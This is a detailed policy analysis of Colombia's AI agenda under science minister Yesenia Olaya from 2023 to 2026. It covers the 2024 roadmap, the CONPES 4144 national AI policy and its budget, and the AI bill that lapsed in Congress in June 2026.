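# Yesenia Olaya's AI agenda as Colombia's science minister, 2023 to 2026

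## The minister, her ministry and the AI roadmap of February 2024

Ángela Yesenia Olaya Requene, a sociologist and anthropologist, was Colombia's minister of science, technology and innovation from 1 May 2023 to 7 August 2026, under President Gustavo Petro. Artificial intelligence became one of the main subjects of her term. Her ministry, known as MinCiencias, presented an AI roadmap in February 2024. The government approved a national AI policy a year later and then sent Congress an AI bill, which lapsed in June 2026.

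Olaya comes from Tumaco, on Colombia's Pacific coast. She studied sociology at the Universidad de Caldas, earned a master's degree in pedagogy and a doctorate in Mexico, and held a research post at Harvard's centre for African and African American research. Her work at Harvard and earlier dealt with migration, gender, territorial development and racial justice. Petro appointed her a vice-minister of science on 4 November 2022, through the Presidencia de la República de Colombia's *Decreto 2148 de 2022* (2022). Her portfolio was "talent and social appropriation of knowledge", which covers the training of researchers and public involvement in science. She used it to advance gender and inclusion policies, according to ILCE's *Excma. Dra. Ángela Yesenia Olaya Requene*, a short official biography.

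She took over the ministry at 33, as the youngest member of the cabinet. MinCiencias' official announcement, *Yesenia Olaya Requene se posesiona como la nueva ministra de Ciencia* (2023), lists five missions for her term: the bioeconomy, hunger, the energy transition, self-sufficiency in health, and science for peace. AI was not one of them, but nine months later she presented a national AI roadmap. She left office when Abelardo De la Espriella succeeded Petro as president, according to Semana's *El solemne mensaje de despedida de la ministra de Ciencia* (2026).

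### What the ministry can do, and who else makes AI policy

Congress created MinCiencias in 2019. The Constitutional Court struck down the founding law in 2021 because it left out the ministry's internal structure, and Congress created the ministry again that same year. The Presidencia de la República de Colombia's *Decreto 1449 de 2022* (2022) lists its functions. The minister formulates science policy, advises the president, prepares bills, represents Colombia in international scientific bodies and can set up committees. The ministry also runs the Caldas Fund, the national research fund. The decree does not give the ministry power to license, inspect or fine anyone who builds or uses an AI system, or any say over what other ministries spend. A science minister can therefore fund AI research and propose rules for AI, but she cannot impose those rules.

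Three other bodies matter as much in AI policy. The Ministry of Information Technologies and Communications (MinTIC) handles connectivity, digital government and much of the state's data policy. The National Planning Department (DNP) drafts the government's cross-ministry policies and tracks their execution. The presidency's administrative department is the president's staff office. These three wrote Colombia's first AI policy in 2019. MinCiencias was not a co-author, and the list of council members at the front of the document includes no science minister.

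A roadmap is guidance from the ministry that publishes it, and other ministries can ignore it without consequence.

A CONPES document carries more weight. It is approved by the National Council of Economic and Social Policy (CONPES), which includes the president and ministers. *Decreto 1869* (2017) defines the council as a collegiate body that advises the government and has no legal personality. An approved document gives named government bodies tasks, dates and estimated costs, and DNP follows their progress in a tracking system called SisCONPES. The estimated costs are not appropriations, and the funding table in the 2019 policy is labelled "indicative". A CONPES document also cannot create duties for companies or rights for citizens, which requires a law passed by Congress.

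### The starting point

Colombia already had a policy covering AI when Olaya became science minister in 2023. CONPES's *Política Nacional para la Transformación Digital e Inteligencia Artificial*, usually cited as CONPES 3975, dates from 8 November 2019, under President Iván Duque. It was mainly about digitalisation and had four aims: to lower the barriers to digital technology, create conditions for digital innovation, train people, and prepare the country for the economic and social changes that AI would bring. The council gave it about 121.6 billion pesos and a five-year term, due to end in late 2024.

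A 2021 ethical framework for AI by Armando Guío Español and two co-authors added nine principles with recommendations for the public sector: transparency and explanation, privacy, human control, security, responsibility, non-discrimination, inclusion, the precedence of children's rights, and social benefit. Under the human control principle, people should keep full control of decisions while a system is new and reduce it later only in proportion to the risk. Under the responsibility principle, everyone in the chain from designer to user should share liability for harm unless someone can show that one participant alone was at fault. These were only recommendations, however, and public bodies were already using automated systems. The roadmap cites a database by Juan David Gutiérrez and fellow academics, who had documented 113 systems that make or support decisions in Colombian public entities.

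### Who wrote the roadmap and whom they asked

MinCiencias titled its roadmap *Hoja de Ruta para el Desarrollo y Aplicación de la Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia* (2024). The credits list Olaya first, then her two vice-ministers. The working team was four AI specialists in the ministry's directorate of technological development and innovation, under Emiro Javier Tovar Martínez. They followed the ministry's method for "mission-oriented" policy, in which officials define a challenge and a measurable mission, establish a baseline, choose "innovation routes" towards the goal, and then draw up an action plan and a governance scheme.

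Sixteen experts commented on the draft: eight academics, five public officials and three people from companies. Five of the academics reviewed the chapter on ethics and governance, but only two people, both officials, reviewed the one on privacy, cybersecurity and defence, which probably most needed outside review. The presidency, DNP, MinTIC, the foreign and education ministries and two technology industry associations also sent comments.

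The public consultation drew 73 people. Three quarters were men, more than half came from academia, and over two thirds held a master's degree or higher. One respondent identified as Indigenous, and about five as Black, Afro-Colombian, Afro-descendant or Raizal (the Afro-Caribbean people of the San Andrés islands). Civil society organisations accounted for about three replies. These figures, from MinCiencias itself, do not support its claim that the respondents guaranteed "a wide diversity". The consultation was a thin basis for a document that lists inclusion among its principles, especially under a minister whose career was in racial justice and inclusion.

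### How it measured Colombia, and the goal it set

The roadmap's mission is for half of Colombia's organisations to have adopted AI responsibly, ethically and sustainably by 2033. How ambitious that is depends on the country's starting point, for which MinCiencias used three inconsistent measures.

Chile's national AI centre produced the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index of 2023 with the backing of several regional bodies. The index scores countries on enabling factors such as infrastructure, data and talent, on research and adoption, and on governance. Colombia came sixth of twelve. The index found that the region had plenty of data but too little computing power to process it and train models, and too few people with AI skills.

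A survey of more than 8,500 firms by DANE, Colombia's statistics office, found that about 9 per cent used at least one kind of AI in October 2022. The most common use was automating workflows or assisting decisions, at 5.6 per cent of firms, while 3.1 per cent used machine learning to analyse data. Firms named cost and lack of experience as the main obstacles.

The ministry instead took its official baseline from the computer company IBM, which put Colombian adoption at 21 per cent. The roadmap calls this the "current" rate but dates it to 2019. It is also more than double DANE's figure. IBM's survey method can explain the gap, since it polled managers who know their company's information technology, and they tend to work at firms that use it. DANE's figure is probably the better guide to the ordinary Colombian business, and from that starting point adoption would have to grow more than fivefold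 to reach the goal.

MinCiencias also justified the 50 per cent goal with a mistaken figure, arguing that it fits a Latin American average of 42 per cent and would make Colombia a regional leader. In the roadmap's own list of IBM statistics, 42 per cent is the world figure for organisations implementing AI, and the Latin American figure is 47 per cent. On those numbers, Colombia would be roughly where IBM's respondents in the region already were in 2023 if it met the goal in 2033.

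The mission's objectives are even vaguer. One is to raise the participation of women and under-represented groups in AI by 50 per cent, but the roadmap gives no baseline for Colombia, so nobody could later tell whether the country had met it. Others are for 100 per cent of applications to be private, transparent and fair, but the roadmap gives no test for any of the three.

### The risks it lists

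On society, the roadmap covers familiar risks: biased data, opaque algorithms, misuse of personal information, job losses, and a digital divide that AI could widen. It focuses particularly on women, Indigenous people, racial minorities and people on low incomes, who stand to lose most from automation. It cites Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47 per cent of jobs are at high risk of automation as a global figure, but the estimate covers only the United States. On defence, it discusses who is responsible when a machine selects a target, and warns that attackers can manipulate AI systems as well as use them.

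The roadmap, unusually, covers climate and environmental risks in its chapter on privacy, cybersecurity and defence, on the grounds that such events damage infrastructure and hamper the armed forces. One table lists ten climate risks, including tropical cyclones, rising seas, coastal erosion, wildfires and landslides. Another lists eight environmental risks, including illegal mining, logging and fishing, illicit crops and the decay of mangroves and high moorland. Both tables present AI as the remedy, with neural networks for early warning, drones to watch remote areas and models to predict where a spill will drift.

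Elsewhere, MinCiencias wrote that energy-hungry algorithms would contradict the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and it mentioned electronic waste. But none of the roadmap's 130 proposed actions would measure or limit AI systems' energy use. The mission includes the word "sustainable", but the programme behind it is mostly about using AI to protect nature.

### The five areas

The 130 actions fall into five areas. The ministry rated every action outside the ethics area by technology readiness level, on a scale from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system proven in use).

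Ethics and governance has 25 actions, aimed at what the ministry saw as low public understanding of AI and low trust in it. The most concrete is a national body or committee to support ethical audits of AI systems, together with a register of the results. Such a body would have been a step towards supervision if it had real powers, but the roadmap does not specify whether it would have any, or whether companies would have to submit to an audit.

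In education, research and innovation, the proposals range from teacher training to joint research centres with industry. One would fund scholarships for doctorates in AI at Colombian universities. MinCiencias was well placed to do this, since it routinely trains researchers and finances science. The scholarships score 3 on the readiness scale, but the scale makes little sense for grants, which are not developed in stages like prototypes.

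For industry, the roadmap proposes robots, connected sensors and digital twins (virtual copies of a factory or process that engineers can test changes on). A typical action is a platform that monitors machinery and predicts breakdowns, rated 7. The area on data and organisations includes both safeguards, such as privacy by design (building data protection into a system from the outset), and commercial software, such as customer-service chatbots and automatic stock control. The ministry rated many of these at 9, already proven in use. The roadmap does not specify whether the state should subsidise, buy or simply recommend products that are already on the market.

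The last area, privacy, cybersecurity and defence, has the name that least fits its actions. Twenty-five of its 30 actions, such as a system to detect illegal activity in forests, concern natural resources, waste, air and water, city planning and natural disasters. The other five concern surveillance, including smart cameras in public spaces, and the description of that group mentions facial recognition. None of the 30 is a privacy safeguard. After the consultation, the ministry added two cybersecurity entries to its list of priorities, "cyberattacks and lack of protocols" and "illegal penetration of AI and adversarial attacks", but these are problems rather than actions.

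That list of priorities was supposed to narrow the options, and in industry it did, keeping three of five themes. In ethics, the reviewers rated all five themes "high impact", and the ministry added thirteen recommendations that the OECD and the development bank CAF had written for governments across Latin America. In education, the ministry added ten new ideas, most of them AI tutors and teaching assistants. The list does not show what Colombia would do first.

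### The launch and the August 2024 promise

Olaya presented the roadmap on 12 February 2024 at the Universidad Nacional in Bogotá. The event programme, MinCiencias' *Lanzamiento de la Hoja de Ruta en Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), lists speakers from DNP and the presidency, but none from MinTIC. Four of the academics on the panels had reviewed the draft. The panel on regulation included Juan Diego Castañeda of Fundación Karisma, a digital-rights organisation, who had not reviewed it.

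The more consequential news that day was the plan for a CONPES document on AI. In the ministry's release, *Colombia ya cuenta con una Hoja de Ruta en Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), Olaya announced that MinCiencias and MinTIC would together ask DNP for technical support to prepare the document, and that it would reflect the roadmap's actions. "We seek to have an approved CONPES in August 2024," she said, and work on those actions would begin once it was approved. She also mentioned a committee of AI experts, a project with UNESCO and a programme called ColombIA Inteligente. The government missed its public target of August by six months.

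The roadmap gave the government one main goal and named five areas of work. It also gave MinCiencias, which had not helped write the 2019 policy, a leading role in the next one. On paper, it committed the ministry to making ethics and sustainability conditions for adopting AI.

The roadmap gives no action its own responsible body, cost or deadline, all of which a plan needs to be enforceable inside government. The closest thing to a division of labour is a long table of "possible actors", in which one entry is "19 ministries". The ministry's own method called for a scheme of governance at this stage, but the finished document does not contain one. Nor does it contain a budget. The OECD's catalogue entry, *Roadmap for the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Colombia* (2025), gives an estimated budget of €4 million a year, with no breakdown, and records that nobody has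 evaluated the initiative.

Its calendar runs from 2024 to the end of 2033, with progress reports every six months. But the indicators for those reports had not yet been written, and the first report was due in June 2024, two months before Olaya hoped the actions would begin.

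## How CONPES 4144 was made and what it asked of the science ministry

CONPES 4144, the National Artificial Intelligence Policy that the council approved on 14 February 2025, set out 106 actions running to 2030, with an owner, cost and date for each. The roadmap had included none of these details for its actions. In the year between the two documents, officials turned the roadmap's long list of ideas into tasks that a ministry could carry out. They also dropped the possibility of sanctions and a plan for Indigenous peoples to govern their own data.

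### The expert committee

Olaya wanted specialists to advise the government while it wrote the policy. On 13 January 2024, a month before the roadmap launch, MinCiencias opened a call for Colombian professionals from different fields with long experience of AI to join a High-Level Committee of AI Experts (MinCiencias, 2024). According to MinCiencias, Olaya included "our valuable committee" at the launch among those who would help draft the CONPES document.

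The ministry was slow to give the committee a legal basis. Its draft resolution, MinCiencias' *Por la cual se crea el Comité de Expertos de Alto Nivel* (2024), is in a file dated 26 August 2024, seven months after the call and nearly three weeks after the draft policy came out. By 11 September MinCiencias (2024) had a second version, which renamed the committee the National Advisory Council of AI Experts. The committee was supposed to help write the policy, but CONPES 4144 made creating the council a task for 2025. The people who applied may have given informal advice in the meantime.

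### The regional dialogues

The ministry consulted far more people for the policy than for the roadmap, which had drawn 73 replies. It held the first regional dialogue in Tumaco, Olaya's home town, on 19 April 2024 and the last in Cali on 10 May, with sessions in eleven other places, including San Andrés and Yopal. MinCiencias' *Informe de los Diálogos Regionales en Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) counts 3,173 registrations. DNP and the presidency's digital transformation office helped run the sessions. The ministry does not credit MinTIC in its account, although Olaya had named MinTIC as her partner in preparing the policy.

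Participants first wrote on sticky notes what they knew about AI, which AI systems had dealt with problems in their area, and which local problems AI might help solve. Facilitators then explained the technology and corrected misconceptions. In a second round of notes, participants described the barriers to AI where they lived and what they could do about them.

This was a sensible way to find out what people knew, but a weak basis for deciding policy. None of the five questions covered which uses of AI the state should restrict or who should be held responsible for harm. The facilitators also gave their briefing before asking about barriers, which may have shaped the answers.

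The participants were more varied than the roadmap's respondents, but still not representative of the country. About 61 per cent were men, and just over half came from academia. Companies accounted for 501 participants, local and regional government for 461 and civil society for 427. The participants included 266 Afro-Colombian, 85 Indigenous and 33 Raizal people. MinCiencias acknowledged the gaps more openly than before, and recommended specific efforts to include women and ethnic groups.

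The gap in internet access was bigger. About 97 per cent of participants had access, whereas the draft policy cites a national survey in which only 36.5 per cent of households with Indigenous members did. The dialogues reached few people without internet access, but many who knew little about AI (41 per cent rated their own knowledge as low).

### What changed between the draft and the final text

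DNP published a draft on 6 August 2024, the month in which Olaya had hoped the policy would be approved. The public had until 15 August to comment on about 80 pages of technical policy, and civil society organisations asked for an extension to 28 August. The draft, CONPES's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), listed actions without a lead body, date or cost, and according to a footnote on its cover, it did not commit the government to any of them. The approved version, CONPES's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), is much easier to execute but softer in several places.

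The draft of CONPES 4144 proposed an independent technical committee that would regularly analyse whether Colombia's AI policies, regulations and ethical frameworks needed updating. In the final text, MinCiencias instead creates a council to "advise and guide" the government on AI, with no requirement for independence or regular analyses. The council can still be independent in practice, but that depends on how the ministry appoints its members and whether it lets them publish.

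Officials also removed the sanctions. The draft provided for regulatory instruments to check whether national public bodies followed Colombia's ethical principles for AI, with penalties where the level of risk justified them. The final version instead has the presidency's administrative department draw up or adopt "rules, ethical guidelines or codes of good practice" during 2025, so a voluntary code would be enough to complete the task. A fair defence of the change is that a CONPES document cannot create penalties by itself, and that the government filed an AI bill three months later.

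The draft had proposed a guide to responsible AI for private organisations, with internal audit methods that would vary with each system's risk. Companies that could show they had adopted the guide in full would get recognition in public procurement, and authorities would treat adoption as evidence of due diligence. This would have given firms a commercial reason to follow voluntary rules. The final governance line drops these incentives and keeps only a set of recommendations, which MinCiencias was to issue in 2025.

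The change most at odds with Olaya's background concerns Indigenous data. The draft called for a data governance model for Indigenous and native populations, which officials would design jointly with the communities to promote "data sovereignty", meaning a people's control over information about itself. The final text instead tasks the Interior Ministry with writing policy recommendations on how the state's data infrastructure can include the needs and knowledge of different population groups. Being consulted about a state system gives a community much less control than setting the rules for its own data. DANE, the statistics office, received a separate task to make data more representative by 2028, which could reduce bias but would not give communities that control.

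The approved policy also dropped some of the draft's ideas for funding research. The draft had suggested grants, soft loans, a possible dedicated fund, and tax incentives for companies and for private investors in AI start-ups. The approved line on research investment has a single action, a joint funding call for universities, research centres and companies in 2025 and 2026.

Some changes weakened the policy, but the final text also requires the government's system for coordinating AI policy to monitor effects on fundamental rights, which the draft did not. It also assigns the work to named bodies and specifies the years for it. The approved version still introduces its plan of action as a "preliminary proposal", wording left over from the draft.

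The most important addition for MinCiencias was a task on hyperscale data centres, which are very large sites that can train and run AI models on an industrial scale. The draft included a national data centre plan and a network of regional centres, but nothing specifically on hyperscale ones. MinCiencias was to create an instrument to enable hyperscale centres or speed up their construction, with renewable energy and water-saving technology. These conditions are important because about 70 per cent of Colombia's electricity is hydroelectric, according to the draft, and therefore vulnerable to drought. The country also has no figures on how much energy or water AI uses.

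### Why an acting minister appears in the approved text

The draft lists Olaya among the council's members, but the approved text lists Octavio Hernando Sandoval Rozo as acting science minister, without giving a reason. He headed the ministry's legal office, a post Olaya had appointed him to six weeks earlier through MinCiencias' *Por la cual se efectúa un nombramiento ordinario* (2025).

Olaya was almost certainly travelling when the policy was approved on 14 February. The day before, Prensa Latina's *Colombian President Pays Official Visit to Doha, Qatar* (2025) named her in the delegation accompanying Petro from Dubai to Qatar. The foreign, mines, culture and information technology ministers were also on the trip, and the approved text lists acting ministers for them too. Sandoval Rozo was already signing as acting minister on 10 February, in MinCiencias' *Por la cual se efectúan unos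 encargos de funciones* (2025). No official explanation confirms that travel was the reason, but since all five travelling ministers had acting replacements, it is hard to read her absence as disagreement with the policy.

The resolution of 10 February covers the absence of the acting vice-minister for talent, who was in the Gulf attending workshops with executives of G42, an Emirati technology company, on infrastructure and hardware that Colombia might deploy with the company. The ministry was discussing large-scale computing with a foreign supplier in the same week that it took on the hyperscale task. The talks may have influenced the policy, but the timing alone does not prove it.

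### The six lines

CONPES 4144 has six lines of work, while the roadmap has five areas. The line on ethics and governance has only six actions. Its main element is a model for dividing responsibility for AI among public bodies. The presidency's administrative department was to define this model in 2025 and then put it into a legal instrument.

The line on data and infrastructure is much broader. It ranges from radio spectrum and rural internet to computing centres, open data and standards for exchanging information between public bodies. MinTIC leads more than half of its actions. The research and innovation line includes the joint funding call and regional AI hubs that would bring companies and universities together. The skills line covers computers for schools, training for workers and basic AI education for the general public.

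The fifth line concerns risks: weak digital security, job losses, misuse of personal data, breaches of intellectual property, inequality, environmental damage, and harm to physical or mental health. The sixth promotes AI adoption in public bodies, companies and regions. Its projects include planning for the energy transition, predicting road damage and distributing medicines in rural areas.

### The tasks for MinCiencias

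The policy's closing recommendations include six requests to the science ministry, MinCiencias. The ministry had largely set these tasks for itself, since it submitted the recommendations to the council with DNP and MinTIC.

| Task | Due | What the ministry had to do |
|---|---|---|
| National Advisory Council of AI Experts | 2025 | Create the council |
| Technology transfer | 2025 | Design and carry out a strategy to move AI from research into companies |
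| Tax benefits | 2025 | Design and present a criterion giving AI projects priority |
| AI for the bioeconomy | 2025 | Design and carry out a strategy to encourage research |
| Hyperscale data centres | 2026 | Design and carry out an instrument to enable or speed them up |
| Public understanding of AI | 2030 | Design and carry out a national strategy |

The tasks differ greatly in difficulty. The tax task is the easiest, because the ministry only had to present a proposal to the national council that grants tax benefits for science, and could complete the task even if no company ended up paying less tax. Under the proposal, projects that develop AI or adopt it to make their production more sophisticated would qualify for priority.

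The two strategies due in 2025 demanded more. For technology transfer, MinCiencias had to work with the business-growth agency INNpulsa and the competition and copyright authorities, because research results need owners and buyers before a company can use them. The bioeconomy strategy was supposed to improve production based on biological resources while giving priority to conservation. Both strategies had to be designed and carried out, which was a lot to do in the ten and a half months left in 2025. Assessing them therefore means looking for projects as well as a published plan.

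Of the six tasks, improving public understanding is the closest to Olaya's earlier work as vice-minister. It requires a strategy for adapting communication to different groups and collecting evidence on what people know. It is also the only task with a realistic schedule, because it has five years to run.

The ministry also led the recommendations for private organisations and a strategy on AI for renewable energy, both due in 2025. It led the joint funding call and the regional hubs as well, which run to 2029. In total, it had at least six products due in the first year. Its draft resolutions show that it had already spent months trying to set up one committee.

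### Where the money goes

The council put the policy's cost at 479,273 million pesos, nearly four times that of the 2019 policy, before adjusting for inflation. The approved text divides the cost as follows.

| Line | Million pesos | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ethics and governance | 634 | 0.13% |
| Data and infrastructure | 284,148 | 59.29% |
| Research and innovation | 11,160 | 2.33% |
| Skills | 18,522 | 3.86% |
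| Risk mitigation | 7,759 | 1.62% |
| Use and adoption | 157,050 | 32.77% |
| **Total** | **479,273** | **100%** |

Each share is the line's cost divided by the total, so governance gets 634 ÷ 479,273, or 0.13 per cent. The plan allocates about 448 times as much to data and infrastructure as to governance.

Even a strict AI law could cost a country very little, because officials already on the payroll do most of the writing, while networks and computing equipment are expensive anywhere. Budgeting 448 times more for computers than for ethics therefore doesn't mean the government cared 448 times more about them. The risk line also pays for some protective work, and adding it to governance brings the share to 1.75 per cent.

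The governance budget is small in absolute terms. It covers six actions over six years, but the whole amount would pay the base salary of MinCiencias's legal chief, the post Sandoval Rozo held, for only about four years and eight months at the 2025 rate of about 11.4 million pesos a month. The money may be enough for guidelines and advisory council meetings, but it could not pay for a standing team to inspect AI systems. None of the six actions would create the ethical audit body that the roadmap had proposed.

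The science ministry has tasks in several parts of the policy, so the research share is not the same as the ministry's budget. The hyperscale task falls under infrastructure, the expert council under governance and the bioeconomy strategy under adoption. Only the policy's annex, which costs each action separately, can show how much the ministry expected to spend.

Each body estimated what its own actions would cost and must find the funds within its sector's medium-term spending limits. The council asked them to prioritize the policy, but a ministry facing cuts could delay an AI project without breaking any law.

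### Execution and the change of government

Each body with a task must report its progress to DNP twice a year. The approved text gives the number of reports as eight, but its calendar lists twelve, from June 2025 to December 2030. Three of those dates fell within Olaya's term. The December 2025 report was the important one for MinCiencias, because four of the ministry's six main tasks were due by then.

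The ministry started on the expert council with much of the legal work done, because draft resolutions already existed from 2024. The drafts are evidence only of preparation, since completing the task required a signed resolution and appointed members.

During the Gulf tour, Colombia and G42 signed an agreement to build three data centres in Santa Marta (Prensa Latina, 2025), a possible first project for the hyperscale task. Energy Magazine describes MinCiencias as the coordinator and the oil company Ecopetrol as a partner. In the same article, Olaya said the first phase would build the centres and transfer technology, and the second would train people with help from the Emirates' AI university. CONPES 4144 requires a general instrument, however, and this agreement covers three sites. The article also gives no capacity, energy source or water use for the centres, so it does not show that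 they would be hyperscale or meet the policy's environmental conditions.

The technology transfer strategy, the tax proposal and the bioeconomy strategy were all due more than seven months before Olaya left office. Her successor, Claudia Benavides, inherited the regional hubs, the long campaign for public understanding and the hyperscale instrument, which was due at the end of 2026.

Benavides also inherited uncertainty about the ministry's future, because a merger of the science and education ministries was under debate in November 2026. A merger would make some sense for AI policy, since a single minister could direct the work on AI in schools and on ethics training in universities, which the Education Ministry leads and MinCiencias supports. The risk is greater for tasks that only a science ministry would naturally defend, such as research funding and technology transfer. Their survival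 would depend on whether the new government still wanted to pay for them.

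## The AI bill of 2025 and why it lapsed

Binding rules on AI required a law, so the government sent Congress a bill twice in 2025. The first attempt ran out of time within weeks. The second had the president's backing and a favourable committee report, but it lapsed in June 2026 without a vote.

### Two filings and no vote

Olaya and Julián Molina, the head of MinTIC, filed the first version on 7 May 2025 as Senate bill 442. According to Análisis Urbano, they wanted AI to be "at the service of human beings" and Colombia to lead the region. The Senate's Sixth Committee appointed rapporteurs, the members who study a bill and recommend what to do with it. Their report, dated 16 June, is in Congress's official gazette, the Gaceta del Congreso (2025). A second report, *Informe de ponencia para primer debate al Proyecto de Ley número 442* (Gaceta del Congreso, 2025), followed two days later.

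By then the legislative year, which runs from 20 July to 20 June, had two days left. Under Article 162 of the constitution, a bill carries over to the next year only if it has passed its first debate, which ends with a committee vote. Bill 442 had not, so the government had to start again.

Olaya, Molina and the education minister filed a new version of the bill on 28 July 2025, together with about thirty members of Congress. It became Senate bill 043 and later also received House number 324. On 8 September the government requested urgent treatment, according to the committee report in the Gaceta del Congreso (2025) of 12 December.

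Under Article 163 of the constitution, the president can send a message of urgency, which gives the chamber thirty days to decide on a bill. If the president insists, the bill takes precedence over all other business. The government can also ask the committees of both chambers to hold the first debate together, which reduces the usual four debates to three. Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Boletín Informativo LexTIC* (2025) records that Bill 043 received both the message and permission for a joint sitting. But the message cannot force a committee to vote, and Congress faces no penalty for missing the deadline.

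The thirty days ran out in early October. The House committee did not appoint its rapporteur until 18 November, and the joint report, which recommended approval, is dated 4 December. The gazette printed it four days before Congress went into recess until mid-March. That left about three months for debate, in a year when Colombians were electing a new Congress and president. On 9 June 2026, El Universal's *Los proyectos de ley que el Senado debe aprobar* (2026) warned about Senate bills that would lapse on 20 June. The AI bill lapsed without a first debate.

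The late report and the election calendar probably explain more of the July bill's failure, although a government with enough votes could have used the three months it had. Hostile committee chairs are an unlikely explanation, because the presidents of both Sixth Committees had co-signed the bill. Pedro Flórez, its Senate rapporteur, had also co-signed it, so his favourable report is weak evidence of wider support.

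Congress let the bill lapse without debate or a vote, as Lozano (2026) says in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley para la Inteligencia*, but Lozano is wrong to call it the only bill that sought to set rules for AI. Senate bill 42, on the promotion and responsible use of AI, had its own committee report in November 2025 (Gaceta del Congreso, *Informe de ponencia para primer debate del Proyecto de Ley número 42*, 2025). The House also had narrower bills on AI and children and on AI in public administration.

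Congress did not merge bill 42 into the government's bill either. Both numbers in 043/324 refer to the government's text, not to two rival proposals. The House printed the same December report in Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de ponencia positiva para primer debate al Proyecto de Ley* (2025). Bill 42 still had a separate entry in a list of bills in the Gaceta del Congreso (2026).

### What the bill would have required

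The rapporteurs' last proposed text, from December, has 37 articles. It covers everyone involved in an AI system, from designers to users, if the system operates in Colombia, affects people there or uses data from there. A foreign company could therefore fall under the law without having an office in the country.

Article 5 sorts systems into four classes according to their intended use, the context, and how likely and how serious the harm would be.

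| Class | Example | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Critical risk | Social scoring by public authorities that leads to systematic discrimination | No general use, with exceptions for research and pilot projects under independent ethical supervision |
| High risk | Software that assesses who qualifies for essential public benefits | Checks before sale or use, risk management, human oversight and an impact assessment |
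| Transparency duties | A customer-service chatbot or a deepfake | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, or label the content |
| Minimal or no risk | A spam filter | Voluntary codes of conduct |

The rapporteurs presented this scheme as an adoption of the European Union's standards. Unlike the EU's AI Act, however, it has no separate rules for general-purpose models. A model that can write code, give medical advice and screen job applicants has no single intended use, so Article 5 would mostly have applied to the products that companies built on it. Article 5 also gives "known and demonstrable" risks priority over "purely speculative" ones, which would have made it harder to justify precautions against dangers that had not yet caused harm.

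The duties depend on each party's role. Developers are responsible for technical quality, robustness and reducing bias, and must be open about what their system can and cannot do. Providers, who sell a system or put it into operation, must first make sure it complies with the law. Implementers, the organisations that use a system for a particular purpose, are responsible for configuring and supervising it. They must also assess the impact of a high-risk system before using it, after any substantial change and at least once a year. Ordinary users only have to follow the conditions of use.

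The bill would have made MinCiencias the National Authority for Artificial Intelligence. The ministry would have listed the high-risk uses, set technical standards and issued binding opinions on a system's level of risk. It would also have chaired a coordinating committee of the planning department, six other ministries and representatives of universities, business and civil society. The bill would also have written into law the expert council that the ministry was to create under CONPES 4144.

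The ministry would have had no power to punish anyone, though. Article 7 left suspensions and restrictions to the "competent authorities" in each sector. Where a sector had no such authority, the ministry could have offered guidance, support and evaluation.

Under the bill, penalties would start with a request to improve and a written warning. The maximum fine would be 3,000 monthly minimum wages, about 4,270 million pesos at the 2025 rate, and authorities could repeat it for as long as the breach continued. They could also suspend activities for up to two years, or close a system and block access to it. Penalties would be a last resort except in cases of serious harm, imminent risk or intent. They would apply only to private parties, while cases against public bodies would go to the Procuraduría, which disciplines public officials.

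The bill would have required employers whose AI systems could displace workers or substantially change their work to offer those workers retraining or another post. The Labour Ministry would have defined "substantial" and checked that employers complied. The bill would not have banned dismissals or set any compensation, so workers would have had no guarantee of a job.

### How the text changed

The bill's main shift came between May and July 2025. The May version, MinCiencias' *Por medio del cual se regula la inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (2025), promised "ethical and responsible" development. The July version added "competitive and innovative" to the title, and economic growth and competitiveness to the article on the law's purpose. The ministry's guide to the July version, *ABC del Proyecto de Ley* (2025), described the approach as adaptive and favourable to innovation.

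The bill's rules changed in the same direction. The May version banned systems of "unacceptable" risk outright, including those that manipulate people's will or serve terrorism or human trafficking. The July version replaced this category with a "critical" class that had exceptions for research and pilots. The May version also required high-risk systems to be registered with the authority, but the July and December versions did not. Without a register, officials would have struggled to know which systems to inspect.

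MinCiencias lost the most power. In May, the bill gave it "supervision, vigilance and control" over compliance with the whole law. By July, the bill gave it only "technical, consultative" and coordinating functions and left enforcement to other bodies.

In December, the rapporteurs made the bill stricter by dropping the July rule that a breach counted as an infringement only if the offender persisted after a warning or official advice. But they also deleted an order to the government to propose AI crimes for the penal code within a year, and an article giving AI projects priority for tax benefits. To satisfy the Finance Ministry, they made several promises optional, including support for AI research and regional development.

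That weakened the schools provision too. El Cronista's *Cambian las escuelas* reports a government plan to bring AI into every level of education, but under the December text the Education Ministry only "may promote" AI content in schools.

Two of the December changes would have caused trouble. One made regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where developers can test a system under agreed conditions, compulsory for high-risk systems. The July version had said such systems "may" go through one; the December version changed this to "must", and the rapporteurs gave almost no reason. The bill allowed the government two years to write the operating rules for sandboxes. It also made developers liable for harm to others during a trial only if they broke the trial's plan, so compulsory trials could have left more people without compensation.

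The other change removed the article on the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, the regulator for consumer protection, competition and personal data. The rapporteurs' summary still names the superintendence as the inspection authority, but the bill itself no longer named an enforcer. The superintendence would have kept its powers under other laws, but this bill gave it no defined role and no seat on the coordinating committee.

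The bill also shows signs of haste. Its list of infringements still refers to systems of "unacceptable risk", a category removed in July. A company accused of running a banned system could have argued that the offence did not match any category in the law.

### A hiring tool under the December text

If a company in Bogotá had bought software to rank job applicants by their CVs, it would have been using AI for personnel selection, which Article 5 of the bill gives as a reference area for high risk. But until MinCiencias held a public consultation and issued a list of specific high-risk uses, the company would have had to decide for itself whether the tool met the general definition, which was a high risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A ranking tool that could discriminate would probably have met it.

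The developer would have to reduce bias and disclose the tool's limits, and the seller would have to explain its intended use. The tool would need a sandbox trial. The hiring company, as the implementer, would carry out the impact assessment. In that assessment, the company would have to describe the tool's purpose, test its accuracy, examine the risk of discrimination, check whether the data were representative and explain how staff would supervise the rankings.

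That would be hard for a company that did not build the tool. The developer may be the only one who knows which CVs the model was trained on, and no article of the bill clearly requires it to share that information. The company also would not have to publish its assessment or send it to anyone, so a poor one could go unnoticed until an authority asked for it.

The bill would do little to help a job applicant rejected by a private company using AI. Public bodies must make AI-assisted decisions understandable and open to review, but the bill does not give applicants to private companies an equivalent right. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI applies to systems that interact with them directly, so it may not cover software that ranks CVs in the background.

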